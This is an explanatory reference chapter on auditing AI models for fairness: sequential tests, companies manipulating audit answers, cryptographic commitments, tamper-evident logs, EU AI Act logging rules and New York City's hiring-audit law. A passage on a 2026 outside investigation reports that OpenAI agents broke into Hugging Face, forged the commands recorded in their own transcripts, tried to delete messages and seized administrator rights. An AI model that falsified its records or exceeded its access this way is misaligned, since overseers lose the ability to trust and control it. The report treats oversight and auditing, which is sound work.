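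The method still works when the model or the population changes. Both groups' rates may rise and fall together without increasing the risk of a false alarm. If a gap opens and stays open, the test will eventually detect it, and Chugg and colleagues prove that the earlier fair period does not substantially delay detection. There is no such guarantee for a gap that opens and then closes. The auditor can also reweight data collected for another purpose, provided the probability of selecting each kind of person is known, but reweighting slows the test.

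An audit of error rates can track a model only as fast as outcomes arrive. ProPublica had to wait two years to learn who had been arrested again, and a company could have replaced its model several times in that period. A low wealth also doesn't certify that a model is fair. If the money for an audit runs out, Chugg and colleagues let the auditor take one last step, which is to draw a random number between 0 and 1 and declare a violation if the wealth exceeds 20 times that number. This step is statistically sound, but a court may be reluctant to accept a verdict that depends partly on a random draw.

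### Stopping early with a verdict either way

*Sequential Fairness Auditing with Limited Output Access* (Pitsiorlas, Sourla and Kountouris, 2026) describes a test that can end in either a pass or a failure. After each prediction, the auditor compares how well the data fit a fairness gap within the tolerance and one beyond it. The audit ends when one fits much better than the other, or if there is still no verdict after 4,000 predictions.

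The test was run 20 times on each of several income-prediction models, with a tolerance of 5 percentage points. When the selection rates of men and women differed by 17 points, the test needed about 200 predictions and was right every time. When they differed by 9 points, it needed about 2,400 and found the violation in 70% to 75% of runs, with the rest inconclusive. When true positive rates differed by about 8 points, 70% to 80% of runs were inconclusive. Wrong verdicts were rare, although the test twice rejected a model whose gap was below 1 point.

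A conventional fixed-sample audit was right in every run on those 8-point gaps. That comparison is unfair to the sequential test, because the fixed sample contained all 3,362 available cases, the same ones that defined the correct answer. A more serious weakness is that Pitsiorlas and colleagues borrowed their stopping limits from a simpler kind of test and do not claim exact error rates for them. The betting method is better for an auditor who needs a guaranteed limit on false alarms.

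### Updates that the company announces

Both tests need a continuing supply of predictions. Ajarra and Basu (2026) ask in *Auditing Fairness under Model Updates* whether an auditor can instead approve future models in advance. The company gives the auditor a random sample of cases with the current model's decisions, and describes the set of models it may switch to. The auditor does not need to know what type of model the company uses now, but must estimate the current gap in selection rates and find replacements with the same gap: one in a weak audit, all of them in a strong audit.

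Ajarra and Basu prove that both kinds of audit are possible if the set of replacements is finite. For infinite sets, a weak audit is possible only if the set's SP dimension, their measure of its flexibility, is finite. The number of cases needed grows roughly in proportion to the SP dimension and to the inverse square of the permitted error. The SP dimension is never larger than the usual measure of how hard it is to learn a model from examples, because many different sets of decisions produce the same pattern of group treatment. For example, a straight line can divide three people into approved and refused in eight ways, but if two belong to one group and one to the other, Ajarra and Basu count only five distinct patterns.

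Searching for a replacement takes far more data than measuring the current gap. With 1,000 possible replacements, a permitted error of 5 points and 95% confidence, their bound gives about 86,000 cases. Estimating one gap to within 5 points takes about 1,200 cases when the rates are near 25%. The search needs more because the auditor judges all 1,000 candidates on the same sample, and one may match the current gap by luck. The bound covers the worst case, so real audits may need fewer cases.

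In small experiments, they replaced a simple model with neural networks or random forests (collections of decision trees) on COMPAS and school performance data. Their accuracy figures are hard to reconcile. They report in the text that the error in the gap is consistently below 0.5 points, but a summary of the results with 1,000 cases gives 2.3 points for COMPAS. The method's assumptions limit it more than its accuracy does. It does not cover updates the company doesn't disclose, and an approved replacement may treat a changed population differently. Testing the new model on a fresh sample is simpler and requires less trust.

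### Why some models are harder to audit

The auditor may also receive answers that differ from those ordinary users get, whether or not anyone intends this. *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge* (Garcia Bourrée, Godinot and colleagues, 2025) cites a study of political polarisation on Facebook. Critics of that study found that the platform's algorithm had behaved differently before and during the research. In the earlier experiments on detecting manipulated answers, yes-or-no answers alone gave no sign of substitution, so the auditor needs other evidence.

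Even well-chosen questions don't guarantee that an audit describes the system people later meet. In *Under manipulations, are some AI models harder to audit?*, Godinot, Le Merrer and colleagues (2024) consider a company that answers an audit truthfully and then switches to another model. The new model must give the same answers on the audited cases, since the auditor could ask about them again, but may differ on all others. The auditor knows what type of model the company uses. They ask how much the gap in selection rates could change while the new model still matches every recorded answer.

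For a type of model flexible enough to produce any pattern of answers, the largest possible difference between two such gaps is

$$2-(s_A+s_B)$$

where *s* is the share of each group's population that the auditor tested. A gap can lie anywhere between −1 and 1, so the difference can never exceed 2. If the auditor tests a tenth of each group, it is still 1.8. The formula contains only the numbers tested, not which people the auditor chose. No strategy for picking cases can therefore beat a random sample. A random sample still measures the gap at the time of the audit, but it provides almost no guarantee about the model that comes afterwards.

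Less flexible models leave less room for a hidden change. Godinot and colleagues tested 500 configurations of four common types of model, with audits that covered a tenth of each data set. On the larger data sets, simple linear models left little room for such a change. On income and school performance data, some models built from decision trees left nearly the full range of 2. The effect was much weaker on COMPAS, where no type of model could fit arbitrary answers well. A regulator could make audits more informative by requiring a simpler model, though that model might be less accurate. Godinot and colleagues conclude instead that regulators need more than the ability to query a model.

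### Labelled data that the company has not seen

An auditor can collect cases independently and establish the right answers beforehand. To audit a platform's moderation system, for example, the auditor might assemble posts that clearly comply with the rules. In the method proposed by Garcia Bourrée and colleagues, the auditor uses such data to calculate the gap in selection rates and to count the company's wrong answers. Answers altered to look fair will often be less accurate, so an error rate above a set threshold suggests that the company's answers did not come from the real model.

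The auditor's data must stay private until the audit. Garcia Bourrée and colleagues prove that a company that knows which answers the auditor would find plausible can always supply answers that look both fair and honest. If the data are private, the chance of detection depends on how far the true answers are from satisfying the fairness standard and how many errors the auditor tolerates. If the true answers already satisfy the standard, the chance is zero, because fair answers need not look inaccurate. If the auditor tolerates as few errors as the theory permits, detection is certain. This calculation assumes that an honest company's model always stays within the tolerated number of errors and that all models within that limit are equally likely.

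A model makes mistakes even when the company hasn't altered its answers, so the error threshold has to allow for them. Suppose the threshold is 15% and the company's model is wrong in 10% of cases. The company could change 5% of the model's answers without crossing the threshold, even if every change were an error. If there were two groups of equal size and all the changes were in one of them, the gap between the groups would shift by 10 percentage points.

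The experiments used census data on employment and photographs of celebrities. Garcia Bourrée and colleagues set the threshold at the error rate of the best model they could train, and gave the auditor between 100 and 5,000 labelled cases. When the task was to recognise whether someone was smiling, giving the auditor more cases reduced the disparity that could stay hidden to almost nothing. In the three other settings, some disparity could stay hidden however many cases the auditor had. The method works best for tasks on which good models rarely err, which do not include predicting default or reoffending.

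The auditor's main burden is collecting and labelling new data for each audit, because the company sees the cases once it answers them. The auditor also has to trust the labels, which is difficult in lending because nobody observes whether refused applicants would have repaid.

### Hiding which cases count

*Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues, 2026) describes a protocol that hides the audit sample in a larger set of cases. The company and the auditor agree on the larger set, and the company records its model's answer to every case in it. The auditor then picks a random sample and retrieves only those answers by private information retrieval, a cryptographic technique for reading entries in a database without its owner learning which ones. The company commits to the database beforehand, so the auditor can check that it did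 not change the answers during the audit.

Hiding the sample matters because a known sample is easy to adjust to. In a balanced audit of 400 cases, two altered answers are enough to hide one percentage point of disparity. If the company does not know which cases count, it has to alter answers across the whole candidate set. The auditor also includes some check cases whose correct answers are known from elsewhere, for instance from using the company's public service as an ordinary customer. The chance that these expose the company is

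$$1-\left(1-q\,\frac{m}{n}\right)^k$$

where *k* is the number of check cases, *m/n* the share of answers that the company altered, and *q* the chance that the company fails to recognise a check case.

In one test, a company tried to hide half of a 16-point racial gap in a model trained on COMPAS data. In an ordinary audit of 1,389 cases, the company had to alter 39 answers, and 50 check cases would expose it 68% of the time. When the sample was hidden among 2,778 candidates, the company had to alter 156 answers, and the chance of exposure rose to 90%. With five check cases, the chance was 11% in the ordinary audit and 21% with the hidden sample. In a test on hate-speech data, where the smaller group made up 8% of the cases, 50 check cases gave a 3% chance of exposure.

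These figures probably overstate the benefit. The formula depends on the share of altered answers, not their number, and a larger candidate set does not by itself raise that share. The share doubled because the simulated company removed its entire gap to be safe, although the tolerance required it to remove only half. The accompanying theorem gives a number of changes linked to a high probability of passing, but does not prove that a company needs that many. A company willing to accept roughly even odds of failing could alter about the same share of answers as in an ordinary audit. The protocol makes passing less certain, but the check cases are still the main way to expose a company.

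The cryptography takes little computing time. Retrieving an entry took about a millisecond from a database large enough for about a million yes-or-no answers, and less than four seconds from one 65,000 times as large. The company must run its model on every candidate, but it reveals no more answers than in an ordinary audit. Both sides must still agree on a candidate set that resembles the real population and includes enough people from each group. The auditor also needs reliable check cases, because the cryptography does not prove that the recorded answers came from the deployed model.

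### Commitments and zero-knowledge proofs

A company can also commit to one version of its model, without revealing it, before the auditor chooses any questions. It publishes a cryptographic commitment, a kind of digital fingerprint calculated from the model's weights. Anyone can later check whether a set of weights matches the fingerprint, but nobody can work out the weights from it, and the company cannot find other weights that match.

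*Trustless Audits without Revealing Data or Models* (Waiwitlikhit, Stoica and colleagues, 2024) describes ZKAudit, a system that combines commitments with zero-knowledge proofs. A zero-knowledge proof shows that a calculation on secret data was done correctly, and reveals only the result. The company publishes commitments to its training data and final weights, along with a proof that training on that data produced those weights. An auditor can then request any calculation on the data and weights, and the company returns the result with a proof that it used the committed versions.

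The auditor could, for example, request the gap in false positive rates on a hold-out sample. Since the company has already committed to its weights, it cannot tune the model to the sample after seeing it. The sample therefore stays usable for auditing that version of the model, but the company could tune the next version to it.

Subject to standard cryptographic assumptions, Waiwitlikhit and colleagues prove that the company cannot fake the training or the result, and that a reader learns nothing else about the data or weights. Checking a proof takes about 10 milliseconds, but producing one is slow. For an image-recognition model, proving a single training step on one image took between 48 seconds and 5.5 minutes, depending on numerical precision. The cost therefore depends heavily on the calculation:

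| Audit | Computing cost |
|---|---|
| Whether a film recommender ranks an item unusually low, to within 5 percentage points | $0.42 |
| The same, to within 1 point | $10.59 |
| Copyright or demographic check of about 1,000 training images | $108 |
| Effect of changing a film recommender's inputs, which requires training it twice | $8,456 |

The $108 demographic check summarised who appeared in the training images and did not audit the model's errors. All these models were small by the standards of 2024, and the costs would be much higher for a large language model. The calculations must use limited numerical precision, which lowered the accuracy of the image models by 0.5 to 0.7 percentage points.

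A valid proof does not show that the training data were sound. Waiwitlikhit and colleagues warn that their system does not protect against deliberately corrupted data and that it reveals the model's architecture. One version relies on secret random numbers from a joint set-up with more than 75 participants, and is secure if at least one of them was honest. Another version uses a different proof technique and needs no such set-up.

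The commitment also does not force a company to use the committed model for its customers. The company could attach a proof to every decision, which might be practical for mortgages but hardly for a social media feed. A less demanding check is to take decisions that real people received and ask the company to prove that the committed model produces the same decisions from the same inputs. The auditor needs a trustworthy record of the inputs and decisions to do this.

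## Audit trails: the records that let a decision be reconstructed

A good audit trail lets an investigator reconstruct a single decision months later and find out why the system made it. Auditors who measure disparities often need the same records, because a log of real decisions is a natural source for a hold-out sample.

### Following one contested decision

Suppose a bank refuses a loan in March, and in June the applicant complains that she owes much less than the bank thought. The bank's log contains this entry:

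| Field | Entry | What fails without it |
|---|---|---|
| Case number | 48213 | Nobody can find the decision |
| Time | 3 March, 14:02 | The investigator cannot tell which lending rules applied |
| Model version | 3.2, with a fingerprint of its weights | A re-run may test a different model |
| Input | Income €31,000, debts €9,400, two years in current job | A re-run is impossible, and a wrong figure stays hidden |
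| Output | Risk score 0.62, above the limit of 0.60: refuse | There is nothing to compare the re-run with |
| Human action | Officer 17 confirmed the refusal | Nobody can tell whether a person reviewed the result |
| Later outcome | None, because the bank made no loan | Across many cases, nobody can calculate error rates |

The investigator finds the entry by its case number and compares the input with the applicant's bank statements, which show debts of €4,900. The investigator then loads version 3.2, checks its weights against the fingerprint, and runs it on the recorded input. The score is again 0.62, so the entry is consistent with the model. With the correct debts, the score is 0.55 and the model approves the loan, so the wrong figure caused its earlier refusal.

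This works only if the log records the debt figure itself, not just that it came from a credit bureau, because a new request in June might return a different number. Some systems, including most chatbots, can give different answers to the same input. For these, the log must also include the settings that control the randomness, and even then a re-run may show only how likely the original answer was.

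The officer's part is harder to reconstruct. *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, published by the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, warns that companies often point to an organisational chart as proof of human oversight. It recommends instead documenting the reviewer's name, their authority to decide, the events that require them to step in, and what happened when the system behaved abnormally. If officer 17 had no authority to overrule the model, the confirmation in the log is very weak evidence of human oversight.

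The entry also does not include the reason for the 0.60 limit. To find it, the investigator needs records from before the release that show who chose the limit, which alternatives they rejected, what data they trained the model on and which groups they tested. appliedAI Institute's *Record-keeping* recommends giving every data set and training run a unique identifier, so that a developer can trace a model back to its data and reconstruct how it was developed.

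### Turning the log into a hold-out sample

An auditor can take all the decisions made with version 3.2, add the outcomes as they arrive, and calculate error rates for each group. The developers may have trained version 3.3 on those outcomes, so the log should record which entries they used. If the log is accurate, its scores are the ones people actually received, so the auditor does not have to submit test cases that the company might recognise and treat differently.

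Missing entries make the sample smaller, but they bias it only if the gaps are related to what the auditor is measuring. In the earlier example, 400 people in group A and 800 in group B did not reoffend, and the false positive rates were 30% and 22%. To save storage, an agency might keep every high-risk score but only one in ten low-risk scores. The rates in the remaining entries would then be 81% and 74%. If the agency discloses the rule and chose the low-risk entries at random, the auditor can estimate the true rates by counting each remaining low-risk score ten times.

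Other gaps are harder to correct. Suppose 60 of the 120 people in group A whom the model wrongly marked complained, and the agency moved their files to its legal department. An export from the main log would contain 60 false positives among 340 people, or 18%, and group A would seem better treated than group B. An auditor who doesn't know about the legal department cannot correct the figure, but might notice the gap if the entries are numbered consecutively, or if the agency sent more letters than the log has decisions.

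Entries can also disappear before the outcomes are known. If Broward County had deleted its scores after six months, ProPublica could not have compared them with two years of new arrests.

### Detecting changes with a hash chain

An organisation that faces a complaint has a motive to alter the log. A hash chain makes such changes detectable. It uses a hash function, which turns a text of any length into a short code, a fingerprint like the one for a model's weights. Changing one character of the text produces a completely different code. Each entry's hash covers both the entry and the hash before it:

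$$H_1=h(E_1),\qquad H_2=h(E_2\,\|\,H_1),\qquad H_3=h(E_3\,\|\,H_2)$$

Here *E* is an entry, *h* the hash function and ‖ means that one text follows the other. With invented codes, much shorter than real ones, a chain of three entries looks like this:

| Entry | Content | Previous hash | Hash |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Case 48213, version 3.2, score 0.62, refused | none | 7c1e |
| 2 | Case 48214, version 3.2, score 0.31, approved | 7c1e | a94b |
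| 3 | Case 48215, version 3.2, score 0.71, refused | a94b | 03f2 |

If someone changes the score in entry 1 to 0.66, its hash becomes, say, 51d0, which no longer matches the hash stored in entry 2. Removing entry 2 also breaks the chain, because entry 3 still contains entry 2's hash, a94b. The bank could repair the chain by recalculating every later hash, but the last hash would no longer be 03f2.

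The bank must therefore regularly give the latest hash to someone outside its control, such as a regulator or the auditor. Otherwise, the bank can rewrite the whole chain or delete the last few entries, and the result will still look valid.

A matching hash proves only that the entries have not changed since the outsider received it. If the bank never logged a fourth application, the chain of three is still valid. The bank could also record a false input or name a model version it did not run, and the hash would still match. Giving each applicant a receipt with the hash of their entry would help with unlogged decisions, since an applicant could then demand to see the entry, but it would not help anyone who never received a receipt.

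### From model records to agent logs

In *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (2020), Brundage and colleagues complained that nobody could hold developers to their claims without audit trails. They recommended that standards bodies develop audit trail requirements for safety-critical uses of AI. The same year, Raji, Smart and colleagues published *Closing the AI Accountability Gap*, a framework for audits inside the company. Each stage of the audit, from defining its scope to testing the system, produces documents that together form a history of the design. Raji and colleagues borrowed the idea partly from medical devices, whose makers have to keep a design history file. Their framework covers the choices made before release, which a log of the system's decisions leaves out.

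AI agents, which carry out long tasks by running commands and using other software, make logging harder. A loan decision has one input and one output, but an agent may take thousands of actions and pass work to other agents. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* (2026) argues that logs of inputs, outputs, tool use and model versions are not enough when people and AI work together. It attributes many serious failures to unclear roles, poor delegation or oversight that nobody exercised, which it says such logs miss. This applies to the loan officer too, but agents create far more handovers to record.

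METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, wants companies to log agents' misbehaviour systematically and investigate the worst cases. Ideally, independent researchers would carry out or at least review these investigations, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. METR soon had a chance to try this.

### The outside investigation at OpenAI

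The outside investigation of OpenAI's agents after they broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 depended on the agents' own records. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR carried it out with Ryan Greenblatt of the research organisation Redwood Research, who was under contract to METR. They spent six days at OpenAI's offices between 29 July and 16 August. Only one visit was planned, but OpenAI invited them back twice to see more data. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) sets out the investigation's terms and findings.

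OpenAI and the investigators agreed on seven questions:

1. Which models took part?
2. What instructions did the agents have?
3. What did they do, and in what order?
4. How did they reason?
5. Did they try to conceal their actions?
6. How did they work together?
7. Did the test they were taking contribute to their behaviour?

OpenAI asked for the last question. The agreement excluded OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the breach, the quality of the company's own inquiry, its planned repairs, and how the behaviour arose in training. The investigation could therefore establish what the agents had done, but not whether OpenAI had followed sound procedures.

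The investigators received about 1,300 transcripts of agents' actions and reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged on an improvised message board. They also interviewed nine OpenAI researchers. They could request further data but could not search OpenAI's systems directly. They also could not re-run the main model, which OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted after the incident.

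On their first two visits, the investigators had only about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. This is a serious form of selective retention, because searching for known signs of an attack tends to miss agents that behaved badly in other ways. For the third visit, OpenAI supplied transcripts of agents that had used the message board, whatever they had done there. To test whether this set was complete, the investigators drew 100 messages at random and looked for the transcript in which each was written. They concluded that the set covered the agents behind well over 95% of the board's activity, and a little over 90% of the activity itself. An auditor could test a loan model's log the same way, starting from a random sample of decision letters.

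Most transcripts also lacked small parts of the agent's activity, and none gave the times of individual actions. The investigators reconstructed these times and checked their method against 20 exact times that OpenAI retrieved. In roughly 7% of the transcripts, agents had made the record show a different command from the one they ran. The forgeries the investigators found were all small trials and easy to spot, but a more successful one might have left no trace. The investigators also saw agents try, without success, to delete messages. By 19 July, agents had gained administrator rights over the computers that stored the message board. OpenAI copied the board on 20 July, so the investigators could not rule out changes made in between.

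A hash chain could have exposed deletions if OpenAI had regularly sent the latest hash somewhere the agents could not reach. But it would not have exposed the false commands, because those entries were already wrong when the system recorded them. To catch these, a company needs the machine that carries out the commands to keep a separate record that the agent cannot write to.

Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens (short pieces of text), so Wijk and colleagues relied on AI assistants to read most of them. The assistants made mistakes that took some time to discover. They ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which had also powered some of the agents on the message board, and the investigators could not rule out that the assistants had misled them.

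OpenAI could redact any non-public information from the published report except the general scope and terms of the work. It allowed 30 verbatim extracts from the agents' reasoning, while the private version had more than 100. The investigators had the right to say whether OpenAI had removed anything important. They said that, except where the report noted it, OpenAI had removed nothing that mattered to their conclusions. This right is a useful protection because readers at least learn whether the investigators were content with the cuts.

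METR took no fee, but it accepted free use of OpenAI's models, which the investigators valued at about $400,000. Stan (2026) highlights this support in *California is deciding who may verify AI*. The investigators also knew that a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in future. They acknowledged that this had influenced some drafting and redaction decisions, but they stood by their conclusions.

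They considered the exercise an excellent precedent. One commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning* disagreed, and asked for the same access and editorial independence that the US National Transportation Safety Board has. Goyal and colleagues describe the work as the only external investigation of the breach. In its technical report, OpenAI also mentions outside advisers, including the security company CrowdStrike, who validated key findings, but OpenAI had engaged them itself.

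The investigators answered most of their questions in some detail, which they could not have done without the transcripts. But OpenAI decided whether the investigation would happen, and the questions, the records and the published text all depended on its consent.

### The EU's logging duties

The European Union's AI Act will make some of these records compulsory for high-risk systems, which include many used in hiring, lending and policing. The Act distinguishes the provider, which develops a system or sells it under its own name, from the deployer, which uses it. In the loan example, the bank is the deployer, and it is also the provider if it built the model itself.

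| Article | Who | Duty | Period |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | Provider | Build the system so that it can record events automatically | The system's lifetime |
| 19 | Provider | Keep the automatic logs under its control | An appropriate time, at least six months |
| 26(6) | Deployer | Keep the automatic logs under its control | An appropriate time, at least six months |
| 18 | Provider | Keep technical documents, including those on quality management | Ten years after the system goes on the market |

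Mishcon de Reya's *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs* shows that data protection law and other rules can change the six-month minimum. Banks and other regulated financial institutions keep the logs as part of the records that financial law already requires. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 18 Documentation Keeping* contains the ten-year rule. An investigator may therefore be able to find out how a provider designed a model long after the records of individual decisions are gone. A lender could have to keep logs for longer than six months, because the period must be "appropriate to the intended purpose" and loans often default later than that, but the Act does not spell this out.

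The Act is also vague about what the logs must contain. Under the European Commission's *Article 12*, they must make it possible to identify risks and substantial changes to the system and to monitor it after sale, and they must let deployers supervise its operation. For most systems the article lists no required fields, so a lender could argue that its log complies without recording the later outcome or even the model version.

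The EU AI Act specifies what logs must contain only for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd. These systems must log when each use began and ended, which database they searched, the input that led to a match, and who verified the result. An auditor could use such a log to calculate how often matches were wrong, if the true identities were known. But the Act does not require logs to include faces that produced no match. Without them, the auditor cannot calculate the false positive rate or how often the system missed someone it should have recognised.

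These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026. In July 2026 the European Union postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act, such as hiring and credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Systems already on the market by the relevant date are exempt until their design changes significantly, and the provider can keep selling new copies of an unchanged design. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design has not changed. A private employer could use an older hiring tool for years without any logging duty under the Act.

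### The ISO/IEC 24970 standard

Technical standards are meant to supply some of the detail that Article 12 lacks. ISO/IEC 24970, an international standard on AI system logging, covers the capabilities a logging system should have, the requirements for recording events, and an information model (a common way to structure the entries). According to the abstract in StandICT.eu's *Artificial intelligence — AI system logging (ISO/IEC FDIS 24970)*, organisations should use the standard together with a risk management system. An organisation would therefore choose much of what it logs based on its own assessment of the risks.

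Smith (2026), in *Two standards, one architecture*, reported in June that the standard had become a final draft, the last stage before publication. iTeh Standards' *prEN ISO/IEC 24970* lists 14 June 2027 as the publication date of the European version. If that date holds, providers will have less than six months to apply the standard before the first logging duties begin.

A separate European draft, EN 18229-1, is more closely tied to the AI Act and was at an earlier stage in June. According to VDE, the German association for electrical engineering, it covers how to choose which events to log, what deployers need for their own monitoring, what the instructions for use should contain, and special rules for biometric identification. It refers to ISO/IEC 24970 for further guidance. Following either standard would show that an organisation can record events in an orderly way, but not that its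 model treats people fairly.

### Privacy, trade secrets and deletion

The log entry that lets the loan applicant prove a mistake also exposes her income and debts if it leaks, and that risk grows the longer the bank keeps it. The conflict between keeping records and protecting privacy is sharpest for data on race, health or religion, which an auditor may need to compare groups. The July amendment lets companies process such data to find and correct bias, but only if other data, including synthetic data, would not be enough. They must delete the data once they have corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first. They must also keep other parties from accessing the data, which on its face rules out giving these records to an outside auditor.

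If a company publishes tables of error rates and then deletes the records behind them, an auditor cannot check the tables. The EU's AI Office supervises certain systems, including those built into very large online platforms. It can order a company to retain data and documents, but the order is useful only if it arrives before the company deletes them.

A hash chain can remain verifiable after the bank deletes personal details if it contains only a hash of them. The bank adds a random secret to the details before hashing them, so that nobody can discover them by trying likely incomes and debts. When the retention period ends, the bank deletes both the details and the secret. The chain still proves that an entry existed, but nobody can re-run the decision.

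Logs can also expose trade secrets. A large collection of inputs and outputs can help a competitor copy a model, so a company has a legitimate reason to fear a leak. That risk can justify limiting who sees the log, for instance by having auditors work on the premises, but it rarely justifies destroying it. A company that cites trade secrets to defend a short retention period therefore deserves more suspicion than one that cites them to restrict access.

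A reasonable compromise with privacy is to keep every entry until the time for complaints has passed, and then keep only a random sample until the outcomes are known. A one-in-ten sample would make an auditor's margins of error about 3.2 times as wide, but would not bias the estimated rates. Once the bank deleted a person's entry, the decision could no longer be reconstructed, so the period for complaints has to be long enough for people to discover that something went wrong.

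## Audit duties in the United States

Few American laws require an outside audit of an algorithm, and those that do ask for very different things:

| Measure | Who it covers | Outside audit | What the auditor examines |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York City, Local Law 144 | Employers that use automated hiring or promotion tools | Every year, since July 2023 | Selection rates by race and sex |
| Colorado, SB 26-189 | Companies that use automated technology in important decisions about consumers | Not among the main duties | Nothing |
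| Illinois, AI Safety Measures Act | Developers of the most capable AI models with revenue above $500 million | Every year, from January 2028 | Compliance with safety rules |
| White House accord | Six companies that signed it | Companies to hire auditors by 31 December 2026 | Model safety |

### Which data a New York City auditor may use

New York City Council's *Local Law 144 of 2021* is the American statute that comes closest to requiring a hold-out audit. An employer or employment agency may not use an automated tool to screen candidates for a job or promotion unless an independent auditor has tested the tool within the past year. The city's rules limit the law to tools whose output the employer relies on alone, weighs more heavily than any other criterion, or uses to overrule other conclusions, including a person's.

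The auditor normally has to use historical data, meaning records of how the tool scored or selected real candidates. These records can serve as a hold-out sample for measuring selection rates, but they do not show which candidates would have done the job well, and the law does not require the auditor to find out. A tool could select men and women at the same rate and still reject a much larger share of capable women than of capable men.

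Employers that use the same tool may pool their data for an audit. An employer can rely on a pooled audit only if it contributed its own records or has never used the tool. The auditor may use test data, meaning any data that is not historical, only if there are too few historical records for a "statistically significant bias audit". The rules do not define that phrase, and its meaning is unclear because statistical significance applies to differences between groups, not to audits. The published summary must explain why the auditor did not use historical data and where the test data came from.

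In one of the city's examples, an employer has used a tool for three years and has enough records, so it may not use test data. In another, an employment agency has six months of records, which are too few, so it may use test data or add its records to those of other employers.

The law leaves many other choices to the auditor. Cen and Alur point out that it does not stop an auditor from leaving out certain time periods, as long as the summary discloses the omission. An employer could therefore exclude the months when its tool treated groups most unequally, and only a careful reader of the summary would notice.

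### Impact ratios and small groups

The audits so far in this reference measured disparity as a gap in percentage points. New York City uses a ratio:

$$\text{impact ratio}=\frac{\text{selection rate of the group}}{\text{selection rate of the most selected group}}$$

The auditor calculates it for each sex, each racial or ethnic group, and each combination of the two. The rules include an invented example of a tool that screens CVs. These are four of its 14 combined groups:

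| Group | Applicants | Selected | Selection rate | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White men | 412 | 215 | 52.2% | 1.000 |
| Asian men | 321 | 167 | 52.0% | 0.997 |
| Black men | 226 | 95 | 42.0% | 0.806 |
| Native American women | 17 | 7 | 41.2% | 0.789 |

Ratios and gaps can rank the same tools differently. Selection rates of 2% and 1% give a ratio of 0.5 and a gap of 1 percentage point, while rates of 90% and 73% give a ratio of 0.81 and a gap of 17 percentage points.

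Federal agencies generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence that a hiring practice harms a group. This four-fifths rule is a rule of thumb, not the legal test for discrimination. Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio. An employer could publish a ratio of 0.3 and keep using the tool without breaking this law, though it might break others.

The auditor may leave a group out of the impact ratios if it makes up less than 2% of the data. The summary must then justify the omission and still give the group's size and selection rate, so a reader can work out the missing ratio. In the example above, the only ratio below 0.8 belongs to Native American women, who make up 0.7% of the applicants, so an auditor could have left it out. There is a reasonable case for doing so, because selecting one more of the 17 women would have raised their ratio to 0.90.

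However, a percentage is a poor way to decide which groups are too small. Another example in the rules has only 168 applicants, so a group of four is above 2% and the auditor has to report on it. Three of the four scored above the median, and their 75% rate ties for the highest, which the auditor uses as the benchmark for every other group. With 100,000 applicants, an auditor could leave out a group of 1,900, even though that is enough people to measure a selection rate to within about 2 percentage points.

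The rules also don't require a confidence interval. In the example with 168 applicants, 45% of women and 54% of men scored above the median, a ratio of 0.82. The formula used earlier for two error rates gives a confidence interval for this gap from about 5 percentage points in favour of women to 25 in favour of men.

Many tools score candidates and leave the employer to set the cutoff. For these tools, the auditor counts the people in each group who scored above the median of the whole sample. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply, and 50 of each score above the median. The impact ratio is 1.0. If the employer then interviews only the 20 highest scorers, and 16 of them are men, the selection rates are 16% for men and 4% for women, a ratio of 0.25, but the audit would still report 1.0.

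Before using a tool, the employer must publish on its website:

- the date of the latest audit and the date it began using the tool
- the source of the data, with an explanation
- the number of applicants, selection or scoring rate and impact ratio for each group
- the number of people whose race or sex the auditor did not know

The summary must stay online for at least six months after the employer last uses the tool. The employer must also notify candidates who live in the city at least ten business days before using the tool on them. The fine is up to $500 for a first violation and $500 to $1,500 for later ones, and each day of unlawful use counts as a separate violation.

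### What employers published

For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 students at Cornell University acted as job seekers and searched the websites of 391 employers in autumn 2023, spending up to 30 minutes on each employer. The searches and follow-up emails to the employers turned up 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. Of the 267 employers advertising jobs in New York City, 14 had published an audit report.

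These low numbers do not show how many employers broke the law. An employer without a report might not use such a tool, or might have decided that its tool carries too little weight in its decisions to require an audit. Two employers could use the same software, and only the one that relied on it more heavily would need an audit. *Null Compliance* takes its title from this situation, in which outsiders can count the employers that comply but not those that don't. Of the 26 employers that answered the emails, 23 wrote that the law did not apply to them.

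Only nine of the 386 published impact ratios were below 0.8. But auditors interviewed for a companion study believed that many of the tools on the market, perhaps most, would fall below 0.8, and some had clients who paid for an audit and then did not publish it. An employer has a reason to withhold a poor result, because a year of daily fines comes to at most $547,500, whereas a poor ratio could help a federal agency or a rejected candidate win a much larger discrimination case.

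For *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) collected every audit they could find up to November 2024. They found 116 audits in 44 reports, and 53% of the audits had at least one impact ratio below 0.8. One audit can contain dozens of ratios, and a single ratio below 0.8 is enough to include it in that 53%.

Of the reports, 75% used historical data and 16% used test data. Gerchick and colleagues could not identify the type of data in the rest. One auditor created test data by generating applicants' scores with a random number function, which cannot show how the tool treats people. Some reports pooled data from several employers, and readers often could not tell how much came from the employer that posted the report. JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington all posted reports on HireVue tools that seemed to include results from the same analyses.

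Another common weakness was missing information about applicants' race or sex, which affected 83% of the audits. Gerchick and colleagues calculated how much it could matter. If *a* people from a group applied, the tool selected *s* of them, and *x* further applicants did not state their group, the group's true selection rate lies between

$$\frac{s}{a+x}\quad\text{and}\quad\frac{s+x}{a+x}$$

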